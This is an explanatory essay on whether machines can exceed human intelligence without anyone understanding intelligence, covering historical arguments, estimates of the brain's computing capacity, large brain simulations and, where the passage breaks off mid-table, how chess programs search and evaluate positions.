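# Computing Power and Artificial Intelligence: Can Machines Surpass Human Intelligence Without Anyone Understanding It?

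## Faster computers, smarter machines and theories of intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines capable of intelligent behaviour. Intelligence has no agreed definition. John McCarthy, who had named the field half a century earlier, described it in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. He acknowledged that researchers could not yet say in general which kinds of computation they wanted to call intelligent.

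Computing capacity is easier to measure than intelligence. It is how much a computer can calculate and store, whatever program it runs. Engineers often give it in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) that a machine carries out each second. That number has grown enormously since the 1940s, and people have long compared it with estimates of the brain's capacity. The comparison can lead people to conclude too quickly that a machine with more capacity than a brain will be more intelligent than a person, and that whoever builds it will have worked out what intelligence is.

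That conclusion runs together three separate claims:

1. Computers exceed the human brain in computing capacity.
2. A machine outperforms people across the range of intellectual tasks.
3. The machine does so because its builders have a theory of intelligence, meaning a general account of what intelligence is and how it works, from which they could design a system.

A machine's computing power, its abilities and its designers' understanding of it can vary separately, as pocket calculators show. A calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, on a chip with a tiny fraction of the brain's capacity, and its designers know exactly why it works. If an engineer sped up the chip until it performed more operations per second than a brain, it would calculate very fast but still could not write a letter. People with no theory of arithmetic could also try to build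 a calculator by wiring up circuits at random, testing them on sums and keeping the ones that do best. With enough patience, they may end up with one that beats people at sums, but they could only find out whether it would get the next sum right by trying it.

The same separation carries over from arithmetic to intelligence in general:

| Machine | More computing capacity than the brain? | Outperforms people across intellectual tasks? | Builders have a theory of intelligence? |
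|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | No, only at arithmetic | No, only a theory of arithmetic |
| Calculator sped up past the brain | Yes | No, only at arithmetic | No, only a theory of arithmetic |
| General machine found by trial and error | Probably | Yes | No |
| General machine designed from a theory | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |

The two general machines are logical possibilities. Calculators don't prove that trial and error can reach general ability, and only actual cases can settle that. Chatbots are a familiar case. In *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, Popescu-Belis (2026) observes that anyone who can build a mechanical calculator understands how to do arithmetic, and asks whether anyone who can build a chatbot understands how human language works. After reviewing seventy years of language technology, he concludes that it has not substantially deepened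 the understanding of how human minds process language.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that talk of machines overtaking humans usually assumes one can rank intelligences along a single line with humans as the benchmark. McCarthy rejected this assumption. He thought intelligence involves many mechanisms, and that researchers had learned to put only some of them into computers. His example was digit span, the ability to repeat a long string of digits, which correlates well with other abilities in children but is trivial for a very limited computer. A machine may therefore be far above people on some tasks and below a two-year-old on others, so surpassing human intelligence means doing better across the range of tasks.

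### Hardware before software

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the main obstacle to machine intelligence was programming, not speed. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing noted that machine parts comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He guessed that 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage would be enough to play the game well, while estimates for the whole brain ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate for fifty years would write roughly a billion (1,000 × 60 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup>), provided none of their work was thrown away. He wanted a quicker method, and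 proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it.

McCarthy still held much the same opinion in 2007. He thought that the computers of thirty years earlier would have been fast enough if people had known how to program them. He also thought that when a program needs a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, its designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. Neither man could test his guess, since nobody had the program. But both guesses imply that computing capacity beyond the brain's might be unnecessary as well as insufficient.

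In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994), later an economist at George Mason University, supposed that designing intelligence from scratch might prove to be one of the hardest design tasks people face. If so, computers with roughly the brain's computing power could well arrive long before anyone knew how to program them with human-equivalent intelligence. Hanson argued that software, like hardware, improves, and that it keeps improving after the hardware is built. For example, programmers in 1994 could make much better use of a thirty-year-old computer than its first users had. Nobody knew how good the brain's software was, and it might well be beyond human programmers when the hardware caught up.

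Hanson accepted that computers would meanwhile beat people at many specific tasks. He proposed an economic test for whether machines still lacked general ability. If the economy produces substantially less when people do substantially less work, machines are not yet doing what people do. This test is more usable than most because it covers the whole range of work and requires no definition of intelligence. To get around the software problem, Hanson suggested copying a brain's software without understanding it, as programmers port a program to a new machine.

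Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, later argued, for a similar reason, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. He held that it needs software as well as hardware. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises the ways he saw of getting that software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or the creation of something equivalent from scratch. A designer starting from scratch might work from a theory of intelligence, or might search and adjust until something works, like the workshop staff with their random circuits.

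### Two meanings of "explicitly models intelligence"

People who think that raw computing power will not be enough sometimes call for a system that explicitly models intelligence. This can mean that the builders have a theory of intelligence and design the machine from it. In the draft encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1978) described the field's ultimate goal in these terms, as understanding intelligence well enough to make computers more intelligent than people. It can also mean that the machine itself contains a model of how intelligence works, perhaps including its own.

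A calculator's design embodies a theory of arithmetic, but its circuits contain no account of how calculators work. Conversely, a machine might in principle form a model of intelligence that its builders never wrote and could not read.

Researchers have tested a modest version of the second possibility by checking whether language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce language, can describe their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how twelve models from six laboratories behaved on nine evaluations, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. They then asked each model to predict its own rates under different conditions, and scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.04 when the models were given a description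 of the situation and 0.24 when they were shown the exact test questions. Models' answers about capable AI agents in general predicted their own behaviour slightly better, at 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model better still, at 0.35. The models' predictions seem to reflect a rough theory of how AI assistants behave, with very little that is specific to the model itself. The larger frontier models were better at predicting the behaviour of AI assistants in general, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

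Some other results are more favourable to the machines. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model given additional training to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another experiment it describes, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgments tracked the probabilities they assigned to the sentences no better than they tracked the probabilities other models assigned. Its verdict on privileged self-access is "mixed". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models, and attributes this to a model's access to its own learned abstractions. It does not conclude from such results that models are aware of how they process anything.

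A machine could score perfectly on these tests and still lack a model of intelligence, just as a man can reliably predict that he will lose his temper at a family dinner while knowing nothing about brains. The experiments do suggest that a machine can be highly capable with a poor model of itself, so existing systems did not have to meet the requirement in the second reading. The dispute over computing power is mostly about the first reading, which concerns what the builders know.

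### Kinds of understanding and their uses

Builders can know how they made a machine without knowing how it does its task. A clear example is the artificial neural network, a program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network does its task. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Training then sets the network's millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight, but in 2019 nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

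That example involves three kinds of understanding. Understanding the parts means knowing how the smallest units behave, for example that an artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. Understanding the method means knowing how to run a process that produces a capable system, here the hundred lines of training code. Understanding the result means being able to explain which internal steps make the finished system intelligent, and Lillicrap and Kording found this kind missing. A theory of intelligence would go further, since it would apply to machines nobody has built yet.

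How much the missing part matters depends on the builders' goal. Understanding the method can be enough to build a system, as it was for the workshop with its random circuits.

It is less clear how much understanding is needed to improve a system. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a finished set of weights is of little use beyond the task it already solves, whereas someone who knows the learning rule, the architecture and the training objective can change them and get something new. On that view, improvement too depends mostly on understanding the method. But this sort of improvement can be slow and wasteful. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that the methods for training neural networks are still found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. (Deep learning is the training of networks with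 many layers.) They expect a mature theory to bring better performance from the same computing budget, with less tuning. Popescu-Belis writes that as models get better at using language, their creators seem to understand less about how that is possible, or which structural changes would improve the models further.

Another question is how well people can predict and steer a system they don't understand. Turing wrote in 1950 that a learning machine's teacher would often know very little about what goes on inside it, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. Teachers of children are in the same position. But predictions based on past behaviour are least reliable in situations nobody has tried. Simon and colleagues give the need to predict and steer AI as a reason for wanting a theory. They argue that governments will probably have to regulate powerful AI in some form, and that it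 is hard to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe.

### Yudkowsky's list and Hanson's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, sharply criticized attempts to build AI without understanding intelligence. He first did so in a parable, *Artificial Addition* (2007), about people who can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their calculators are lookup tables that experts fill in by hand. The experts try to improve them without finding out what addition is. They propose entering more facts, building a machine that learns from the Web, using evolution, making calculators as powerful as a brain, scanning every neuron, and training a neural network to add without anyone knowing how it works.

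In December 2008 he put the case directly, in a post that forms part of his long online debate with Hanson; Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprint it. There he listed five proposals for building "true AI":

1. Calculate how many operations the brain performs per second, buy a supercomputer that matches it, and run the best available neural network algorithms on it.
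2. Wait for the internet to become so huge and complex that intelligence emerges from it. (Yudkowsky heard this one in half of his interviews.)
3. Program a very large number of common-sense facts into a computer and let it reason about how they relate.
4. Scan the human brain in enough detail to duplicate it part by part.
5. Evolve an AI with a really huge amount of computing power, since natural selection produced the human brain.

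He wrote that all five are ways to make yourself believe that you can build an AI without understanding exactly how intelligence works. But he granted that copying the brain and simulating evolution would each eventually work with enough time and resources, though simulating evolution might require a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets.

He objected to the attitude. Not knowing how a neural network solves a problem is a fact about the person, he argued, and cannot be what makes the network work. In his view, people who find intelligence mysterious mistake their own ignorance for a discovery that intelligence is impenetrable. Without insight, nobody has good grounds for promising success, any more than a medieval alchemist had for promising gold. He added, almost in passing, that even if someone did build an AI without understanding how it worked, they could not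 predict that anything good would come of it.

The objection about unjustified promises concerns building, and it is weaker than Yudkowsky's objection about prediction because people do build things they do not understand. A reader made this point in a later LessWrong discussion, *Seq Rerun: Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, noting that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that outperform other methods. The later success of neural networks supports the reader's point. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023) returns to the parable with that hindsight. It had seemed obvious that people who could not build an adding machine could not build one that understands language, because addition is simpler than language. The essay concludes that the metaphor fails here. The objection about prediction still holds, because people can build a machine that works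 without being able to foresee its behaviour.

His favourite comparison, with flight, also supports both sides of the argument. He wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds somehow fly, and that you need a concept of aerodynamic lift. But according to Simon and colleagues, inventors first developed aeroplanes through trial and error and inspiration from nature. This helped to motivate aerodynamic theory, which then led to better aircraft. Steam engines likewise came before thermodynamics, and in both cases the theory helped improve machines that already existed.

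Hanson's reply questioned a different assumption, that there is a compact insight to find. He agreed that insight has power, but said that "some systems can just be a mass of details", and that mastering such a system means mastering the details. He thought anyone counting on future insights should ask how many are needed and how often they come along, and he did not find the record encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to find them in a reasonable time.

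Elsewhere in the debate, Hanson explained what he meant by details. He argued that an AI, like a cell or an economy, would need a great deal of content as well as a good structure. He called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and said an AI's makers would have to find a way for it to inherit much of what humanity already knows.

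Lillicrap and Kording's argument supports Hanson on how much content a machine needs. They note that three rules are enough for unbeatable noughts and crosses, while nobody has found a compact set of rules for playing Go well. Much of what people know is more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that children and clowns tend to hold them. Such facts have to be learned from the world because no general principle yields them, and a machine that performs like a person has to store a great many of them. But the argument is also compatible with a small insight, because the rule by which a network learns can still fit in a few pages of code. Hanson assumed that someone would have to master the details, but a learning rule lets the machine gather them from data, and its builders may never read them.

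## Computers with the capacity of a brain

A manufacturer can state how many operations a chip performs each second, but nobody can do the same for a brain, because neurons, the cells that carry its signals, do not add and multiply decimal numbers. A figure in FLOP/s for the brain is therefore an estimate of how fast a computer would have to be to do what the brain does, if it had a suitable program. Credible estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand or more.

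### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from a piece of nervous tissue that scientists understood fairly well. The retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, picks out edges and movements at about a million points in the image and does so about ten times a second. Robot vision programs do similar work, so Moravec knew roughly what it costs a computer. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the price at about 100 instructions for each detection:

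100 instructions × 1,000,000 points × 10 times a second = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second

He reckoned that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for the whole. (An instruction and a FLOP are different things, but for figures this rough the difference hardly matters.)

The weak step is multiplying by 100,000, which assumes that brain tissue everywhere does about as much computation per cubic millimetre as the retina. Other ways of scaling up look just as natural. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would have meant multiplying by only 1,000, for a result of 10<sup>12</sup>. An earlier version of his calculation did scale by neurons and came to 10<sup>13</sup>, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, presumably because it used different neuron counts.

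Moravec meant his figure of 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it allows 1,000 instructions per second for each, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. A computer that fast could still be much too slow to simulate a brain cell by cell.

### Counting synapses

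The more common method starts from the brain's wiring. Neurons send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. An estimate requires the number of synapses, the average number of spikes that reach each one per second, and the number of operations a computer needs to imitate the arrival of a spike.

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than thirty experts about these numbers. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates that the brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. He assumes that neurons spike 0.1 to 1 times per second on average. Many older estimates used about 100, but spikes take energy, and according to one study he relies on, an average of 1.8 per second in each neuron of the cortex would take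 more energy than the whole brain normally uses. His simplest estimate for the operations is one per spike at each synapse, because an arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can imitate that with a single addition.

With the lower number of synapses, one spike per second and one operation per spike, the sum is:

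10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP = 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s

This estimate happens to equal Moravec's figure, but the agreement between the two methods is less impressive than it looks. Assuming ten times as many synapses raises the estimate to 10<sup>15</sup>, and then assuming a spike only every ten seconds lowers it back to 10<sup>14</sup>.

One addition may also be too little. The current through a synapse rises and decays over some milliseconds, and one engineer allows 40 operations to capture that. Synapses also change in strength as the brain learns, which Carlsmith thinks might take anywhere from less than one operation per spike to a hundred. He settled on 100 operations per spike as his high figure for the signal itself, which brings the top of the range to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. He got the same range by separately estimating the computation that determines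 whether each neuron fires. Simple models of a neuron take about 100 FLOP/s and a detailed classic one about a million, and there are 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. He acknowledges that the two ranges are not really independent, since he chose the low and high values loosely in both cases.

The brain also signals through chemicals that drift between cells and through glia, the cells that surround and support neurons. Some of these signals certainly affect thought. Carlsmith leaves them out of the sum because he expects imitating them to add little, since most are slow or act on whole groups of cells at once.

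Two changes in assumptions would raise the estimate well above his range. His method counts no computation for a synapse that is waiting for a spike, but some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that alone takes 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. A faithful model may also need much more computation if dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals, do complicated calculations. One artificial network that learned to predict the behaviour of a single detailed model neuron needed about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, so 10<sup>11</sup> such networks, roughly one for each neuron in the brain, would need 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

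Carlsmith thought the arguments for lower numbers were stronger than those for higher ones. He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is required.

He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. A builder can learn from the count that 100,000 bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need far fewer. For the same reason, none of these estimates gives the minimum computing power needed for intelligence.

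### How the machines compare

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a very large set of linear equations. The table pairs each estimate with the first top-ranked machine that exceeded it on this test.

| Assumptions | FLOP/s | First machine above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, a spike every ten seconds, 1 operation per spike | 10<sup>13</sup> | Earth Simulator (Japan), 2002 |
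| Moravec's retina, scaled by volume | 10<sup>14</sup> | Blue Gene/L (US), 2005 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, a spike every second, 1 operation per spike | 10<sup>15</sup> | Roadrunner (US), 2008 |
| The same, with 100 operations per spike | 10<sup>17</sup> | Summit (US), 2018 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each updated every millisecond | 10<sup>18</sup> | Frontier (US), 2022 |
| 10<sup>11</sup> neurons at 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s each | 10<sup>21</sup> | None |

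In November 2026 the fastest machine on the list was LineShine, in Shenzhen, at 2.198 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is about 22,000 times Moravec's estimate and 22 times the top of Carlsmith's range. The machine is still several hundred times too slow for the row of the table that requires the most computing power.

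However, the ranking test gives these machines flattering scores because their processors work on data stored close by. A second test, in which the processors spend much of their time fetching scattered numbers from memory, is probably closer to what simulating a brain would require. Xinhua reports LineShine's score on that test as 22 petaflops, or 2.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, which is a hundredth of its ranking score and back inside Carlsmith's range.

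Most new hardware now goes to companies that train and run AI systems. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI computing power equals that of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip (reported in 翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*). An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations per second, the speed that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a brain. The company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 2024, with a nominal speed of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, and companies have built larger clusters since. All the world's AI chips together would match 15 million brains if each brain requires 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, but only 15 if each requires 10<sup>21</sup>.

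Computing capacity includes memory as well as speed, and the brain's memory is harder to match. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes in total. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing that much would take 1,250 of them, even though one is supposedly fast enough to process it.

No advance in machine intelligence followed when a computer passed one of these marks. Roadrunner went to Los Alamos, where it mostly simulated nuclear weapons. Moravec had expected this. He wrote that the owners of such costly machines would keep them for physics, since "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available" for everything else. The dates in the table are therefore a poor test of what computers with the capacity of a brain can do, because almost nobody was trying to make them think. The exceptions were a few groups that used them to simulate large numbers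 of neurons.

### A cortex the size of a cat's

In November 2009 a group led by Dharmendra Modha at IBM's Almaden Research Center announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. They called their paper "The Cat is Out of the Bag". The simulation had about 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses, and ran on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. A cat's cortex has nearly a billion neurons and more than six trillion synapses, so the model was somewhat larger than a real one. It was about 4.5% of the size of a human cortex.

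Memory limited the size of the simulation. Each synapse took up 16 bytes, so the synapses alone needed about 142 of the 144 terabytes. To reduce computation, the program updated every neuron at each small time step but updated each synapse only when a spike reached it. Simulating one second of activity still took nearly eleven minutes when neurons fired once per second on average, and longer when they fired more.

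Each neuron was a short set of equations that reproduced the firing patterns of real neurons but left out most of the mechanisms that cause them. The synapses could learn in the limited sense that a connection grew stronger if its spikes tended to arrive just before the receiving neuron fired, and weaker if they tended to arrive just after.

Nobody had a wiring diagram of a cat's cortex, so the group had to invent one. Anatomists had measured how the cortex divides into six layers and roughly how often each type of cell in one layer connects to each type in another, or to the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. The IBM program created connections at random in those proportions. The simulated cortex therefore had about the right number of connections of each kind, but the individual connections did not match those in any real cat's brain.

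The running model showed some behaviour that nobody had programmed directly. Neurons formed groups that fired repeatedly in the same order. Activity across large areas rose and fell at 8 to 12 cycles per second, and also above 30, as it does in real brains. When the researchers gave the model a triangular stimulus, activity spread from the thalamus to the fourth and sixth layers and then to the others, with delays like those measured in animals. The model did not recognise the triangle, and no one had given it any means of doing so.

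Press reports went much further. The New Atlantis collected some of their claims, including that the simulation was "significantly smarter" than a cat, and partly blamed the researchers for emphasizing the comparison with a cat. It also observed that anyone could simplify the neurons further, fit more of them into the same machine, and call the result "ape-scale" or "human-scale", and that these labels would mean just as little.

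Henry Markram, who ran the rival Blue Brain project in Lausanne, was angrier. His project had begun in partnership with IBM, and in a letter to IBM's chief technology officer, copied to reporters, he called the announcement a scam and "nowhere near a cat-scale brain simulation". His scientific objection was that Modha's neurons were far too simple. Blue Brain divided each neuron into hundreds of electrical compartments to track the voltage along its branches, whereas IBM's neurons had no branches. By that standard, he said, the simulation was "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity".

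The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung thought that Markram's attack also applied to Markram's own work. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published by Scientific American, he grants that Markram's neurons were more faithful than Modha's, but points out that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and say that they are like a brain. Neither group had a clear criterion of success. Someone could in principle test a finished simulation of a person by talking to it, but while the model is still nowhere near a person, researchers need another way to tell whether they are getting closer.

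Seung's other objection was about wiring, and he aimed it at Blue Brain. Markram's model assumed that neurons connect more or less by chance wherever their branches happen to touch. Researchers had already found violations of that rule, and Seung suspected that it survived only because nobody had mapped the connections. If the wiring is wrong, the simulation will be wrong too, however good the neurons are. The same objection applies to IBM's model, which also drew its connections at random. (Later simulations of the fruit fly start from a map of the actual connections.)

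Markram's objection seems to me the least damaging, because nobody knew how much detail a neuron model needs. Seung himself notes that very crude models approximate many neurons well. The random wiring is a more serious problem. If what a brain knows and can do lies mostly in which neurons connect and how strongly, then a randomly wired cortex leaves out what enables a cat to catch a mouse.

In Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, the science journalist John Horgan cites the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, who was on the whole optimistic about artificial brains. Sejnowski observed that neither simulation had senses or could move anything, and that their activity looked like that of a brain asleep or in an epileptic seizure. It is hard to see how such a model could show intelligence even if it had any.

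IBM's group saw the simulator as a tool for testing theories of the brain, much as physicists use a particle accelerator. They did not expect thinking to emerge by itself, and they said the brain's core algorithms were still undiscovered.

Dawn's peak speed was about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, five times what Moravec thought a whole human mind would need, yet in this run it simulated one twenty-second of a human cortex more than 600 times slower than real time. If the required speed scales proportionally, simulating a full human cortex in real time would have needed about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. Moravec's estimate could still be right, because it was for programs that do the brain's work efficiently. Nobody knows what those programs would be, and copying the neurons instead takes far more computing power.

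### Larger simulations

Four years before the cat, Eugene Izhikevich, a mathematician then in San Diego, had already simulated a network as large as the human brain. He did not have the memory to store the strengths of its synapses, which Carlsmith puts at 10,000 terabytes, so his program generated the wiring afresh at every step and then threw it away. Other groups have since run simulations on several of the world's largest machines:

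| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 50 days |
| IBM on Dawn, 2009 | 1.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 8.9 × 10<sup>12</sup> | about 11 minutes |
| IBM on Sequoia, 2012 | 5.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 26 minutes |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 40 minutes |
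| Fudan University, 2024 | 8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 4.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 32 seconds |

Izhikevich's network produced brain-like rhythms, as the cat model later did, and he stopped it after one simulated second. IBM's 2012 run did roughly what The New Atlantis had said someone could do. It had several times as many neurons as a human brain, but they were simplified units from a chip IBM was designing, and the company said the run was not a biologically realistic simulation of a brain. The Japanese and German team that used the K computer in 2013 connected its simulated neurons at random and was mainly testing whether the software could handle a network of that size.

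Some later simulations reproduced more than rhythms. In 2020 a Japanese group used the K computer to simulate a cerebellum of human size, with 68 billion neurons. The cerebellum sits at the back of the brain, helps to control movement and contains most of the brain's neurons, packed in a very regular arrangement. The group tested its model on the reflex by which the eyes follow a moving scene, and obtained firing patterns like those recorded in animals. This is a much better test than reproducing rhythms, because the researchers knew in advance what the circuit was for, but it covers only one reflex.

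The Fudan group, in Shanghai, used scans of a living person's brain to set the strength of the connections between regions in its model, though scans cannot show individual synapses. The group then adjusted the model until its activity matched scans of the person's brain at rest. The match was close, but it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be, because the group had fitted the model to those scans. The group also showed that the model could respond to visual input.

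The 2025 simulation of a mouse cortex came from the Allen Institute in Seattle and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, with other Japanese partners. It has far fewer neurons than the cat model and ran on Fugaku, a machine nearly a thousand times as fast as Dawn. Almost all of the extra computing went into modelling each neuron in more detail, including its branches, much as Markram had wanted. For each simulated second, the team used roughly 7,000 times as much computing per neuron as IBM had in 2009. The model covers 86 regions and draws on the Allen Institute's measurements of mouse cells and of the pathways between regions. Those measurements don't determine the individual connections, which are still guesses. The synapses do not change with experience, so the simulated mouse cannot learn, and it has no body.

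After twenty years of such work, the hardware is far better and the simulations are more realistic, but none has come close to doing what the animal does. In 2009 Markram said he could build a human brain within ten years, but nobody has done so yet. More computing power would have let him run a larger or more detailed network, but he still would not have known how to connect it.

### Does cheaper computing bring intelligence closer?

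If McCarthy was right that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough, estimates of the brain's capacity are irrelevant. A typical research machine of that decade ran at about a million instructions per second, one hundred-millionth of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

Moravec thought that this opinion had held the field back. By his account, general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but AI researchers kept using machines that ran about a million instructions per second, "barely insect power" on his scale. The main reason was lack of money, but habit and a lingering belief that such machines ought to be enough also played a part. Progress sped up when their computers got faster. At a million instructions per second, a computer could track a white line on a mottled background, and at a hundred million it could follow a road. Programs that read printed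 text became good at around ten million, and at a hundred million they could learn new typefaces from examples.

This is good evidence that the programs people wrote did better on faster machines. It does not rule out McCarthy's cleverer program, which might have worked on a slow one. I suspect storage is the bigger problem for his view. A medium-sized computer of 1980 had about a million bytes of memory, which would have been too little if Hanson was right that an intelligent machine must hold a great mass of detail.

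The philosopher David Chalmers agreed with McCarthy that the difficulty lay in software, but he did not need to assume that old computers were fast enough. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) judged from the history of AI that software was the main bottleneck, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He therefore thought that hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He also defined intelligence separately from speed, so a system that only runs faster does not become more intelligent. He expected the software bottleneck to cause delay, but still put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

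The brain simulations support his view. They had all or much of the hardware they needed, but lacked the information that experience and evolution have stored in a brain's connections, which is effectively software.

A good reply, though, is that people can use computing power for more than running finished programs. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) sets out an argument that several AI researchers and commentators, including Moravec, had already made in some form. The first step is that hardware will keep improving until processing power beyond the brain's is cheap. The second is that someone will then probably develop the software for broadly human-level AI within about two decades. The second step is the controversial one, because it assumes that cheap hardware helps people produce the software.

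Faster computers might help people produce intelligent software in at least two ways. Researchers can try more ideas, and can run inefficient programs that work when nobody has found an efficient one. They can also leave part of the programming to the computer, as Moravec noticed in the 1990s. On slow computers the best vision programs were carefully written by hand, but on computers a hundred times faster, a program had so many adjustable settings that a learning procedure set them better than an overworked programmer could. Carlsmith makes the same point about modern machine learning, where training uses computing power and data to produce software that people would not otherwise know how to make.

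Training a neural network takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify a picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train. A computer with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s could in principle classify the picture in a hundred-thousandth of a second, but would need nearly three hours to train the network. A machine that just matches the brain's capacity could therefore run the finished program, but is likely to be too small to find it by search, which might take impractically long.

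Cheap computing does not guarantee that a search will succeed. The search also needs a goal, such as a high score on some measure used to compare programs, and data or practice to learn from. Chalmers's point still holds to this extent, since people have to choose these things. But they may be much easier to supply than a theory of intelligence, and the trained language models of the 2020s are strong evidence that they can be enough for a great deal of progress. The cat-scale model of 2009 had trillions of synapses that changed with use, but its builders gave it no task to improve at.

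## Chess machines: from Deep Blue to AlphaZero

Unlike the cat-scale simulation, chess provides a task with a score. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and rating systems turn those results into a number for each player. Researchers can therefore measure how much a program improves with a faster computer, advice from grandmasters, or practice.

### How a program looks ahead

The classic chess program has two parts. A search works through the moves each side could make, the replies to them, and so on, which form a tree. An evaluation function scores each position where the search stops. The search has to stop somewhere because a player has about 30 legal moves on average, so there are 30<sup>10</sup>, or about 590 trillion, possible sequences of ten half-moves (five for each side).

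The evaluation function is usually a weighted sum:

value = w<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>f<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>f<sub>3</sub> + …

Each f is a number that describes a feature of the position, and each w is a weight for how much that feature matters. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the features in a typical program, such as the pieces each side has left, how freely they can move, the arrangement of the pawns and the safety of the king.

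A toy version could count 1 for a pawn and 9 for a queen, and add 0.1 for every legal move that White has in excess of Black. Suppose that White can either bring out a knight or take a pawn with the queen, and that Black has two replies to each:

| White's move | Black's reply | Pieces | Extra moves for White | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring out a knight | Advance a pawn | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
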